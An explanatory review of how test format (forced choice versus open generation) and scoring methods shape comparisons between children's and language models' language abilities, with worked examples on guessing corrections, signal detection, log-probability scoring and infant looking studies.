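# Comparing children's and language models' language abilities: forced-choice tests and open generation

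## What children's tests and language models' tests ask for

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers who study children's language acquisition have begun to give these models versions of children's tests, and computer scientists now report children's scores alongside their models' scores. The comparison interests researchers partly because models need far more language than children do. In *DEVBENCH*, a collection of seven tasks with data from children and adults, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that understanding this gap would help researchers build better theories of learning and models that learn from less language.

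Comparisons between children's and language models' abilities depend on the format of the test. In forced choice, the test-taker picks the answer from a small fixed set by looking, pointing, touching or selecting. In open generation, the test-taker must produce the answer in speech or text without being given options. Young children mostly take forced-choice tests. Models take both kinds, and researchers can also read the probabilities that a model computes, which no child could report. The two formats differ greatly even when they test a single item, such as whether the learner knows the word "dog".

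### The word "dog" in three children's tests

Looking-while-listening is a common test for two-year-olds. *On the Structure and Source of Individual Differences in Toddlers' Comprehension* describes a version for 24-month-olds that tested twelve words, including "dog". Two pictures, say a dog and a shoe, stay on a screen for seven seconds. A recorded voice says a phrase such as "look at the dog", timed so that "dog" comes two and a half seconds in, and the researchers measure where the child looks. Here the dog is the target and the shoe is the distractor, or wrong option. Each picture is the target as often as it is the distractor, and appears equally often on the left and the right, so a child who simply likes dogs gains no overall advantage.

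The score is the time a child spends looking at the target divided by the time spent looking at either picture. Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, pooled experiments of this type with 2,555 children aged six months to six years. They count looking time within a window that opens 0.2 seconds after the noun begins and closes at 2 or 4 seconds (the field has no agreed length). Chance level, the score expected from guessing, is 0.5. The child only has to look, and Fernald, Zangl and colleagues call the method "low in task demands" in *Looking while listening*, a chapter that describes it. Frank and colleagues note that very young children may have some idea of what a word means even if they can't point to the right object.

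A four-year-old usually takes a picture-selection test. In a standard version, the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, an adult shows the child four pictures and says something like "point to dancing" (an example from *Examining Additive and Synergistic Relations Between Preschool Self-Regulation and Executive Function Skills*). The starting point depends on the child's age, and testing stops once the child misses eight or more items in a set. For "dog", the child has to realize that pointing is expected, look over the four pictures and choose one. The choice also depends on the distractors, which in the four-picture task that Tan and colleagues use range from close to distant in similarity to the target word, so a dog might appear with a fox, a horse and a spoon.

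The third test is naming. The adult shows a picture of a dog and asks what it is. The child must recall the word without help and pronounce it well enough for the adult to recognise it.

Researchers can report either of the last two tests as "vocabulary". *The Emergence of 5-Year-Olds' Behavioral Difficulties* draws on a British and a German cohort whose children averaged 38 months at testing. The British children named pictures from a booklet of 36, while the German children chose one picture out of four. The study treats both scores as vocabulary skills but notes that the measures differ. The raw scores therefore can't show whether one country's three-year-olds knew more words.

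Choosing a picture tests comprehension, and naming one tests production. Parents' reports suggest how far apart the two can be. *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages* (Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues, 2019) uses checklists on which parents mark each word as one the child "understands" or "understands and says", and reports that "dog" is among the first words children say. In *Input and Processing Factors Affecting Infants' Vocabulary Size*, a study of 19-month-olds, the parent-report figure for understanding "dog" is 88 per cent. *Interrogating Early Word Knowledge* (Weaver and Saffran, 2025) gives both figures for other words at 18 months: 97 per cent of infants understand "ball" and 84 per cent say it, while 86 per cent understand "sock" and 38 per cent say it. The same infants can therefore look advanced or slow with "sock" depending on which measure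 is used. When Weaver and Saffran tested 52 infants on eight words, parents' reports did not overall predict where the infants looked. The researchers treat neither measure as ground truth.

It is well established that children's comprehension typically develops before their production. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 children in which comprehension typically came first and exceeded production. The two abilities draw on shared knowledge, but success in one does not guarantee success in the other.

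Some researchers would drop forced-choice tests from the comparison. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) argues that young children cannot give reliable judgements about sentences, so there is no children's score to compare with a model's judgements, and that child research therefore measures natural speech instead. Its gold standard is a criterion from 1973. Under this criterion, a child has acquired a form after supplying it in at least 90 per cent of the places where adult grammar requires it. This is a good argument against asking a three-year-old which of two sentences is more grammatical. It is much weaker against looking and pointing tests, which require no judgement about language, and the looking data from thousands of children are hard to reconcile with the idea that only speech counts.

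### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

p(w) = e^(z_w) / Σ_v e^(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it (in practice, one adds their logarithms).

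To generate text, a procedure outside the network picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a stop signal or the text reaches a length limit. The procedure can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens, and at zero the procedure nearly always picks the most probable one.

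Suppose a model that accepts images receives a photograph of a dog and the opening words "A picture of a". Its probabilities for the next token, invented for this example, are 0.40 for "brown", 0.30 for "puppy", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.001 for "shoe". There are at least three ways to test the model's knowledge of the word "dog".

Probability scoring compares only the probabilities of "dog" and "shoe". The model passes because "dog" is 150 times as probable, without being asked a question. In open generation, the model writes a caption. If the procedure always takes the most probable token, the caption starts with "brown" and may well continue with "puppy", which a marker looking for the word "dog" scores as a failure. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) makes the general point that the distribution is the same however the model is evaluated,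 but comparing options can reveal a difference that sampling would never show.

In a prompted judgement, the researcher writes out a question, such as which word fits the picture, A for "dog" or B for "shoe", and reads the reply. The result depends on the probability of the letter "A" after a long instruction, which comes from a different distribution than the probabilities of captions. Hu and Frank used both methods on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one respect so that only one is acceptable, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In probability scoring, the model only has to give the first sentence a higher probability than the second. In the prompted version, they showed the model both sentences and told it to respond with 1 or 2. They ran each pair in both orders, since a model may favour a digit or a position. Prompting generally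 produced lower scores than probability scoring.

Many vision-language models do not write at all. The best-known design, CLIP, has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a sentence. Training pulls the two lists together when picture and sentence belong together and pushes them apart when they do not, so the closeness of the lists serves as a matching score. To imitate the toddler's test, one scores "dog" against the picture of the dog and against the picture of the shoe. Tan and colleagues then convert the scores m into shares of choices, which they can set beside the shares of children who chose each picture:

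share of picture i = e^(β·m_i) / Σ_j e^(β·m_j)

β sets how strongly the shares favour the higher score. With scores of 2 and 1, a β of 1 gives the dog 73 per cent of the choices and a β of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Tan and colleagues pick the β that brings the model closest to the human answers. This is sensible for comparing patterns of error, but it means the resulting shares are not an independent measure of how sure the model is. They also found little agreement on how to obtain a matching score from models that generate text.

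### What each format adds to the word

Psychologists call the extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank say that the literature has no precise definition, but they informally describe a task demand as a feature of the task that poses challenges unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, larger numbers make the arithmetic in a sum harder, whereas putting the sum in a story about apples adds a task demand, because the child must also follow the story. Removing the story reduces the demands without making the arithmetic test more lenient. The demand gap is the difference in score between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same ability.

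For "dog", the demands fall out roughly as follows.

| Format | Interpret an instruction | Hold options in memory | Inhibit a response | Plan speech or text | Follow an output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking-while-listening | Hardly: gaze tends to follow the word | Two pictures, both in view | A little: leave the more eye-catching picture | No | No |
| Picture selection | Yes: "point to" | Four pictures, all in view | Yes: not the first or favourite picture | No, only a point or touch | One picture |
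| Picture naming | Yes: a question | No options | Yes: other words that come to mind | Yes, in speech | Usually one word |
| Probability scoring | No | No: the researcher compares the scores | No | No | No |
| Picture–sentence matching | No | No: the researcher compares the scores | No | No | No |
| Prompted judgement, A or B | Yes | Yes: both options are in the prompt | Yes: a habit of answering "A" | Barely | Yes: a letter or digit |
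| Caption generation | Usually | No options | Yes: other fitting words, such as "puppy" | Yes, in text | Sometimes |

The rows for models are partly based on analogy with the rows for children, which draw on decades of research on memory, attention and inhibition. Models don't have to control the movements of speech, for example, and Hu and Frank concede that it is unclear how such challenges show up in a model's computation. They count a demand as low when the test resembles what the model did in training or narrows the range of possible answers.

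Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. English-speaking children around the age of two or three often leave out the subject of a sentence. Either their grammar allows this, as Italian grammar does, or they know the subject is required but find the full sentence too hard to produce. Their speech alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment that tested comprehension instead. Thirty children aged two and a half to nearly four watched a story, heard a puppet say a sentence, and judged whether it was true. Adults understand "eat the apple" as a command, and the children should have too if their only difficulty was in speaking. They understood such sentences differently from adults, which favours the grammatical explanation. Poor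 production therefore sometimes does reflect competence, and testing in a second format can show whether it does.

### Headlines about models and children

Reports that models trail six-year-olds have become common. *KidVis* (2026) reports a score of 67.33 for GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and 95.32 for its human group, which it presents as the level of a six-year-old. *BabyVision* (2026) compares models directly with children aged 3 to 12. Both test vision rather than language, but in either field, a headline that gives only an age and a gap leaves the reader unsure what the children and the models each had to do. If the children pointed and the models wrote, some of the gap may come from the added difficulty of writing. The reverse also happens, when a model picks from options and the children had to speak.

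A test's format can determine whether a model produces a score worth reporting. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on video from head-mounted cameras worn by infants. Its predecessor scored near zero when it had to answer without options, so researchers had to work from its logits. The new model answers in words, and the team adapted the looking-while-listening task into a multiple-choice question, with the model's reply replacing the child's gaze. They report that it outperforms GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, on some tasks. However, it had first received training examples for most of those tasks, and the team had tested adults but not yet children on the adapted versions. The result is informative about training small models, but it leaves open how either model compares with a toddler.

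Even careful studies test children and models under different conditions. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave letter puzzles to children aged seven to nine and to several models of the time. With the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o got 85 per cent right and the children 62. With a list of unfamiliar symbols, GPT-4o dropped to 48 while the children stayed level, at 67. The children heard spoken instructions about "secret code" letters. The models read theirs, received a worked example that the children did not, and had at most ten tokens for a reply. The example presumably helped the models, but the token limit may have hurt them by leaving no room to write out intermediate steps. Dupoux (2018), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, treats such differences as unavoidable, since adults get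 instructions, infants get an apparatus and machines get an interface. On this view, the researcher's job is to keep each of these from distorting what the test measures.

Low scores need particular caution. To name the dog, a child must know the word and also meet every other requirement in the naming row of the table. A correct answer is evidence that the child met them all, but a wrong answer or silence does not show which one the child failed to meet. Suppose 50 of 100 children know the word. Of those 50, 30 say it and 20 do not because they are shy, distracted or unable to pronounce it. One child who does not know the word says it by luck. Then 30 of the 31 children who succeed know "dog", but so do 20 of the 69 who fail. Concluding that the children who failed do not know the word would be wrong for more than a quarter of them.

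The asymmetry weakens when the test offers options, because guesses then succeed more often. It is also possible to reach the right answer without guessing or knowing the word. Weaver and Saffran point out that a toddler who knows "shoe" but not "dog" can look at the dog by ruling out the shoe. Models can use shortcuts too. *BabyVision* cites a finding that models could score 42.9 per cent on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge with pictures, without seeing the pictures.

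## Why the same knowledge scores differently when chosen or produced

A test-taker who understands every instruction and uses no shortcuts will still score differently when choosing an answer than when producing one. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the two formats convert the same knowledge into a score in different ways. This is easiest to see in a language model, because researchers can read its probabilities directly.

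### One state of knowledge, four scores

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a dog and has to name the animal in one word. In this invented example, it gives "puppy" a probability of 0.20, "dog" 0.06 and "cat" 0.01. Thousands of other words share the remaining 0.73, each less probable than "puppy". A researcher who wants to know whether the model knows the word "dog", and counts only that word as correct, could report any of four results.

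| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose between "dog" and "cat" | Right |
| Choose between "dog" and "puppy" | Wrong |
| Draw a word at random, in proportion to the probabilities | Right 6% of the time |
| Always output the likeliest word | Never right |

The model is the same in every row. Hu and Frank point out that choosing requires a less precise estimate of the probabilities than producing does. When the choice is between "dog" and "cat", the model only has to rank "dog" higher, and the probability of "dog" could fall to 0.011 without changing the result. To output "dog" as its most likely word, the model would have to rank it above every other word in its vocabulary. To say "dog" in most of the random draws, it would have to give "dog" more than half of the probability.

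A single choice can also be scored in several ways. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes three: whether the right option is the most probable, its share of the probability given to the options, and its raw probability. If "dog" is right and "cat" is wrong, for example, these scores might be 1, 0.86 and 0.06. The first score can make gradual learning look like a sudden breakthrough. If the probability of "dog" climbs steadily from 0.001 to 0.009 while "cat" stays at 0.01, the score remains at 0, and it jumps to 1 only when "dog" overtakes "cat".

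The way models are scored can reverse a comparison between them. Qian and colleagues scored six models, each trained on a different collection of Norwegian text, in two defensible ways. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.6, which means 12 of the 15 pairs of models swapped order. The scoring methods differed in five respects, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them.

Researchers cannot read probabilities from a child, who gives only one answer per trial. If 100 children are tested once each and 60 point to the dog, those 60 might always do so, or each of the 100 might do so 60 per cent of the time. Repeated runs of one model show how consistently it answers, but a single trial per child cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

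### Synonyms and answer length

"Puppy" is only a small mistake, but exact-match scoring marks it wrong because it accepts only the listed word. If the researcher also accepts "puppy", the score for random draws rises from 6 to 26 per cent, and the score for the most likely word rises from 0 to 100.

Synonyms can also distort scores when a researcher compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little, so "puddle" can score higher even if the model gives far more probability to baths than to puddles overall.

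Their remedy is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability without the question. If "puddle" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0005 after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is", the question makes it 4 times as probable. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase (again invented), the question makes it 100 times as probable, so it now scores higher than "puddle". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, object that this creates a new unfairness, because an answer that suits many different questions has a high probability to begin with, and dividing by it lowers the answer's score.

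They also show that synonyms cannot change the choice when the probability outside the options is smaller than the top option's lead. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, which is still below 0.55. The invented model's choice of "dog" over "cat" does not meet this condition, because its lead is only 0.05 and 0.93 lies outside the two options. Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy for some models.

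A child's picture test mostly avoids the problem, because it keeps the word fixed and varies the pictures. The closest equivalent for a model is to compare the probability of "dog" given the photograph of the dog (0.06) with its probability given a photograph of a shoe (say, 0.0001). "Puppy" still takes some probability from "dog" in the first case, but the result would change only if "puppy" took nearly all of it. Comparing a word with itself also removes any effect of its length.

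When the options are different strings, their lengths affect their scores. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, none of which can be above zero, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes, the shortest option may then score highest simply because it is short. The usual fix is to divide the total by the number of tokens or characters, but this can overcorrect and favor longer options.

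Suppose the model compares "dog", a single token with a probability of 0.06, with "hippopotamus", which it splits into three tokens. The first has a probability of only 0.01, but the rest of the word is then easy to predict, so the other two have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99. The natural logarithms sum to −2.8 for "dog" and −4.7 for "hippopotamus", so "dog", the correct answer, scores higher. The averages per token are −2.8 and −1.6, so "hippopotamus" now scores higher. Dividing by the number of characters gives the same wrong answer.

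Averaging log probabilities instead of summing them raises scores on some tests and lowers them on others. For the largest version of GPT-3, Holtzman and colleagues report that averaging raised accuracy from 57.6 to 77.2 per cent on HellaSwag, where the model picks the continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5 to 67.0 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, notes that dividing by the number of characters can change the result of "yes" against "no" just because "no" has fewer letters. Hu and Frank summed the log probabilities in one of their reasoning tasks and averaged them in another, where answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50" differ in length. That is reasonable, but it means a model's forced-choice score depends on a judgement that researchers don't have to make when a child points to an answer.

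### Correcting for guesses

Forced choice gives credit for luck. A child who points at random will be right half the time with two pictures and a quarter of the time with four, so the same percentage can reflect different amounts of knowledge. The standard correction assumes that a child either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If k is the share of answers known and m the number of options, then

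proportion correct = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives

k = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is 1/m. Suppose 62.5 per cent of answers are correct. With two options, k is 0.125/0.5, or 0.25. With four, it is 0.375/0.75, or 0.50. One can check this by counting: if 25 of 100 children know the word and the other 75 guess between two pictures, 37.5 of the guessers will be right on average, which makes 62.5 in all.

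Examiners have used the same rule in another form for about a century. This form gives one point for each right answer and subtracts 1/(m − 1) points for each wrong one, where m is the number of options. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace it to 1924 and include it among the 21 scoring rules they collected. Depending on which of these rules is used, someone who knows half the answers on a two-option test can expect a score from 0 to 87.5 per cent. Current tests of models use this rule too. *MuseBench* (2026), for example, applies it because its questions have different numbers of options.

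The correction removes the average effect of guessing but not the effect of luck on an individual child's score, and with two options it doubles both the differences between scores and the random error in them. It also produces negative values, which Qian and colleagues set to zero for their models' scores on whole tasks. Doing this for individual children would be a mistake because it would inflate the group average. If each child guessed on all of eight two-picture trials, the corrected scores would average zero, but setting the negative ones to zero would raise the average to about 0.14, as if children who knew none of the words knew one in seven.

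The formula's weak point is its assumption that children guess blindly. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* reviews evidence that people draw on partial knowledge when they guess. Suppose no child in a group knows the target word, but each knows enough to rule out two of the four pictures. Half of them will then choose correctly, and the formula will give an estimate that a third of them know the word. Guesses can also be worse than random. Children who do not know the word "wolf" may all point to the more familiar dog. If only 10 per cent of the group choose correctly, the formula gives −0.20, which is impossible for the share of children who know the word.

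One response is to let the test-taker decline. In a study of memory for smells, *Is Novelty Detection Important in Long-Term Odor Memory?*, the researchers added "neither" to a two-option test because both smells could seem new to a participant, leaving no honest answer. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested a similar option on language models in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, after removing the correct answers from some questions in a reading test. Listing "none of these" among the options made all eleven models less likely to answer the unanswerable questions, but it also made ten of them more likely to decline questions they could have answered.

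### What the wrong options test

The choice of distractors affects how much a child needs to know to answer correctly. A child who has only a vague idea that "dog" means some kind of animal can pick the dog out from a shoe, a spoon and a chair. If the distractors are a fox, a wolf and a cat, the same child would have to know more precisely which animals the word covers. The chance level is 25 per cent in both cases, so correcting for chance does not account for this difference.

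Eltahir and colleagues measured how much easy elimination can add to a score. They pooled the options from several multiple-choice questions about the same passage into one list, and the model had to answer each question from that list. Five questions with four options each, for example, made a list of 20. The resulting drop in accuracy, which they call the elimination credit, ranged from 0.03 for the strongest model to 0.24 for the weakest on QuALITY, a test with long passages.

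A longer list also leaves less room for lucky guesses, and the correction adjusts their figures for this. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.955 with four options and 0.923 with twenty, which become 0.94 and 0.92 after correction. These are close, so the assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly fits Gemini well. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 0.704 and 0.467, which become 0.61 and 0.44. The assumption does not fit Qwen as well, since it implies that the two corrected scores should be equal.

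To test whether the longer list itself had lowered scores, Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages. Every text model then scored at least as well as it had on the original four-option test, so the plausible wrong answers had caused the drop. This suggests that forced choice inflates the scores of weak test-takers most, and that the usual correction leaves much of that inflation in place. But the evidence comes from models, and a four-year-old looking at pictures may eliminate options more or less often than they do.

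### When knowledge comes in degrees

In signal detection theory, each option produces evidence whose strength varies randomly from trial to trial. The evidence for the right option is stronger on average by d', measured in standard deviations. The test-taker picks the option with the strongest evidence on that trial, so errors happen when a wrong option's evidence is strongest by chance. The theory doesn't assume that the test-taker either knows the answer or guesses.

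With two options, the test-taker is right when the difference between the two strengths is above zero. That difference has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because it combines the variation of both options. So

proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. At d' = 1 this is Φ(0.71), or about 76 per cent. With m options, the right one has to beat all m − 1 others at once:

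proportion correct = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. The integral runs over every strength x that the right option might have, and Φ(x)^(m−1) is the probability that all the others fall below it. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, computed the values for up to 1,000 options. This is what d' = 1 looks like as the options multiply:

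| Options | Chance (%) | Correct at d' = 1 (%) | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 76 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 25 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 39 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 1.7 | 0.02 |

The bottom row roughly approximates production. If naming a picture were only a choice among a thousand words, a child with d' = 1 would almost never get it right, though the same child would do fairly well choosing between two pictures. This calculation leaves out any difficulty in remembering or pronouncing the word, so some of the gap between comprehension and production scores would remain even if speaking were effortless.

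The two theories make different predictions, so a study could test them against each other. Suppose children score 76 per cent with two pictures. If they either know a word or guess, they know 52 per cent of the words, and with four pictures they should score 0.52 + 0.48/4, or 64 per cent. If their knowledge comes in degrees, they should score 55 per cent. A study of ordinary size could detect that nine-point difference. Until someone establishes which theory is right for a given test, a corrected percentage is no more neutral than d′. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* makes the same point about memory tests, where percentage correct also rests on a model in which a person either has the memory or does not.

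The signal detection formula for several options also has a weakness, because it requires the strengths to vary independently and every distractor to be equally easy to reject. Using a fox as a distractor for a dog breaks both conditions. Whatever makes the dog picture look like a dog on a particular trial will often make the fox look like one as well, and the fox is harder to reject than a spoon. So a child's d' can change with the set of distractors.

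### Words and children of different levels

Both approaches so far treat all words alike, although "dog" is easier than "walrus". They also compare children who may not have seen the same words, since many tests give harder items to those who are doing well. Item-response models deal with this by giving each child an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. With a floor for guessing, the formula is

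P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c is usually close to 1/m, and a sets how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger children. When a child's ability equals the word's difficulty, the fraction after (1 − c) is one half. With no floor, as in naming, the child then has a 50 per cent chance of being right. That chance rises to 62.5 per cent with four pictures and 75 per cent with two. All three chances correspond to the same ability in the model, so it is a version of the correction for guessing applied item by item.

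Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, use models of this kind for children aged 5 to 12, whose vocabulary test asks them to match a word to one of four pictures. The number of options sets the floor for each item. For the language models, they count the share of correct answers over at least ten runs, shuffling the options each time so that always answering "A" does not help. The children's estimates and the language models' percentages are therefore not directly comparable without a further step, such as estimating how the children would have done on items they never saw.

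A fixed floor brings back the assumption that everyone guesses equally well. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Modeling person guessing as a random effect*, propose giving each person a separate floor. In their simulations, this recovered the true difficulty of the items better than the standard model. However, they generated the data with a separate floor for each person, so the result shows that the method works if people differ in this way, but not that they do.

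Accounting for the floor does not remove differences in task demands. The calculation above used the same difficulty (b) for "dog" in naming and in pointing, but naming is harder because the child has to recall and pronounce the word. If b is higher for naming, a demand gap should measure the difference that remains between the formats.

### Why log odds do not remove chance

Hu and Frank report most of their demand gaps in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct. This is useful because log odds stretch out the top of the scale, where a few percentage points can represent a lot of improvement. A rise from 50 to 73 per cent and a rise from 90 to 96 per cent are both steps of about 1 in log odds. However, log odds do not correct for guessing.

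A model can show a large demand gap even when it has no hidden ability for the harder format to mask. If it knows nothing about a task, it can guess on a two-option test and get 50 per cent, a log odds of 0. Suppose that in open generation it gives the right answer by chance 1 per cent of the time, a log odds of −4.6. The demand gap is the difference, 4.6. With four options, the gap would still be 3.5. A production score of zero makes the gap infinite, and Hu and Frank had to leave one small model, Pythia 1B, off a graph for having an infinite gap.

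The gap can also shrink for uninteresting reasons. Suppose a smaller and a larger model both guess on the two-option test, but the smaller one produces the right answer 0.1 per cent of the time and the larger one 1 per cent. That difference of less than one percentage point in production cuts the gap by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. This matters because Hu and Frank predicted that the gap would shrink as models grow, and found that it did for most of their models.

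Correcting for guessing first removes the false gap. The model that guesses between two options gets a corrected score of 0, and its production score of 0.01 needs almost no correction, so the forced-choice test gives no evidence of extra knowledge. A researcher who prefers log odds can at least check that the forced-choice score is clearly above chance before interpreting the gap. The problem does not arise when both formats have the same chance level, as in Hu and Frank's comparison of probability scoring with prompted judgements of grammar. The model picks one of two sentences in both formats, so a pure guesser has a gap of zero.

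## Looking as a measure of what infants understand

The corrections for guessing assume that every trial ends in an answer, but in a looking test the infant glances back and forth between two pictures, and the researcher records only how the time divides between them. To conclude from this that an infant understands "banana", the researcher needs a linking assumption, a rule that connects a measurement to the knowledge inferred from it. The assumption here is that a child who understands a word will look longer at the picture that matches it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how much longer, or what kind of understanding is enough.

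### From glances to a score

In *Roses Are Red, Socks Are Blue*, Pomper and Saffran (2016) describe in detail how they ran looking-while-listening with 56 three-year-olds. The pictures first appear in silence for two seconds so the child can see what they show. In "Find the sock", the word "sock" begins about 0.9 seconds into the phrase. The caregiver wears opaque sunglasses so they can't steer the child. A camera films the child's eyes, and coders who don't know which side the sock is on mark each 33-millisecond frame as left, right or away.

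Only the frames from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds after the start of "sock" count. An eye movement takes time to plan, so an earlier one can't be a response to the word, and a much later one may be unrelated to it. If a child spends 1.0 second of this window on the sock, 0.4 on the other picture and 0.1 looking away, the score is 1.0/1.4, or 71 per cent. Pomper and Saffran dropped a trial if the child looked away from both pictures for more than a third of the window.

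Some pictures attract infants whatever they hear. One way researchers correct for this is to subtract the share of time an infant looks at a picture before hearing its name from the share afterwards. If a baby looks at a face 60 per cent of the time before hearing "face" and 65 per cent afterwards, the corrected score is 5 percentage points. This works only if the baby looked around before hearing the word.

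The other way is to use each picture as its own control. Suppose a baby looks at a banana 62 per cent of the time on hearing "banana", and 54 per cent of the time when the same pair of pictures is on the screen and the word is "hair". She prefers the banana whichever word she hears, so her raw scores, 62 per cent for "banana" and 46 per cent for "hair", don't show that she knows only "banana". The effect of the words is the difference in her looking at the banana, which is 8 percentage points. The average share of looking at the named picture is always 50 per cent plus half this difference, in this case 54 per cent. Because this method gives one score for the pair, it can't show whether she knew "banana", "hair" or a little of both.

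### Words at six months

Until about 2012, most researchers thought that infants began to understand words between 9 and 15 months. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, tested 33 infants aged 6 to 9 months on 16 words, half related to food and half for body parts. The infant sat on the lap of a parent, who wore a visor, heard a sentence such as "Look at the apple" over headphones, and repeated it aloud so that the infant heard a familiar voice. In 32 trials the infant saw a pair of pictures, one from each category, and in 16 a single scene, such as a table with four food items on it. The study measured where the infant looked from 0.367 to 3.5 seconds after the start of the word, a window chosen because younger children respond more slowly.

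On the paired pictures, the mean difference score was 0.074, so infants spent about 53.7 per cent of their looking time on the named picture. An infant who watched the pictures throughout the window would have looked at the right picture for about a quarter of a second longer than the wrong one. The effect is small but unlikely to be luck, because 26 of the 33 infants had a positive score, and we would expect only 16 or 17 if the words made no difference. The six- and seven-month-olds were above chance on their own, with a mean of 0.058. For the scenes, Bergelson and Swingley subtracted looking before the word, and the gain was 0.042 when averaged over infants. Averaged over words, it was 0.023, just short of statistical significance.

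When asked which of 395 words their child understood, the infants' parents most often answered none. Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, replicated the result with new words and with short videos in place of photographs. The 49 infants, aged 6 to 16 months, again looked at the named item more than chance predicts. In both studies performance rose sharply at around 14 months, and in the first it had hardly changed between 6 and 13 months. Bergelson and Swingley suggest that older infants may follow whole sentences better, or may have realized that the experiment is a game of finding things. Understanding the game would raise infants' scores even if they knew no more about the words.

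### Infants who did not look longer

Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021), in *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, expected to find the same in German. They played 28 two-syllable nouns, recorded by a man the infants did not know, to 42 infants and scored 14 pairs of pictures with the same kind of difference. Only 17 of the 42 infants had a positive score. The effect size was 0.026 standard deviations, practically zero, and the data were almost six times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. The 95 per cent interval for the average score ran from −0.039 to 0.046, which excludes an average as large as the American infants' 0.074.

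But the oldest group did no better. Only 8 of the 17 infants aged 11 to 14 months had a positive score. Hardly anyone doubts that infants understand some words at that age, and parents in the study reported that their children understood 11 or 12 of the 28 words on average. So the test probably missed some knowledge in the one-year-olds, and it may have missed some in the six-month-olds too. The infants also gave usable data for fewer than eight of the 14 pairs on average, which makes each child's score noisy.

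The unfamiliar voice is one possible cause of the German six-month-olds' failure. Steil and colleagues cite a later English-language experiment by Bergelson and Swingley in which infants of 8 to 10 months failed when a stranger spoke, although both younger and older infants succeeded. Since the younger infants succeeded, a stranger's voice does not explain why the German six-month-olds failed.

Another possible cause is the choice of pairs. In *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants*, infants succeeded only when one word in the pair was much more common than the other. They may have been matching a word they often hear to a thing they often see, without knowing that the word names that thing. Steil and colleagues found some support for this across their 14 pairs, where infants did better when parents rated one word as much more frequent than the other (a correlation of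 0.49). When they instead counted words in recordings of German families, the correlation was −0.43, and it changed to 0.27 once they removed one pair, "car" and "plate". With so few pairs, it is hard to conclude much from these correlations. The Norwegian result is more troubling for the linking assumption, because it suggests that infants may look at the right picture without knowing the word.

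### What 53.7 per cent can mean

Even if every infant in the 2012 study used real word knowledge, the average does not determine how many words they knew. Suppose an infant looks at the right picture 75 per cent of the time when she knows the word and 50 per cent when she doesn't. An average of 53.7 per cent then means that the infants knew about 15 per cent of the words on average, or two or three of the 16. If knowing a word raises a young infant's looking only to 60 per cent, the same average means that they knew 37 per cent, or about six words. In either case, the known words could be spread evenly over the group or belong mostly to a few infants.

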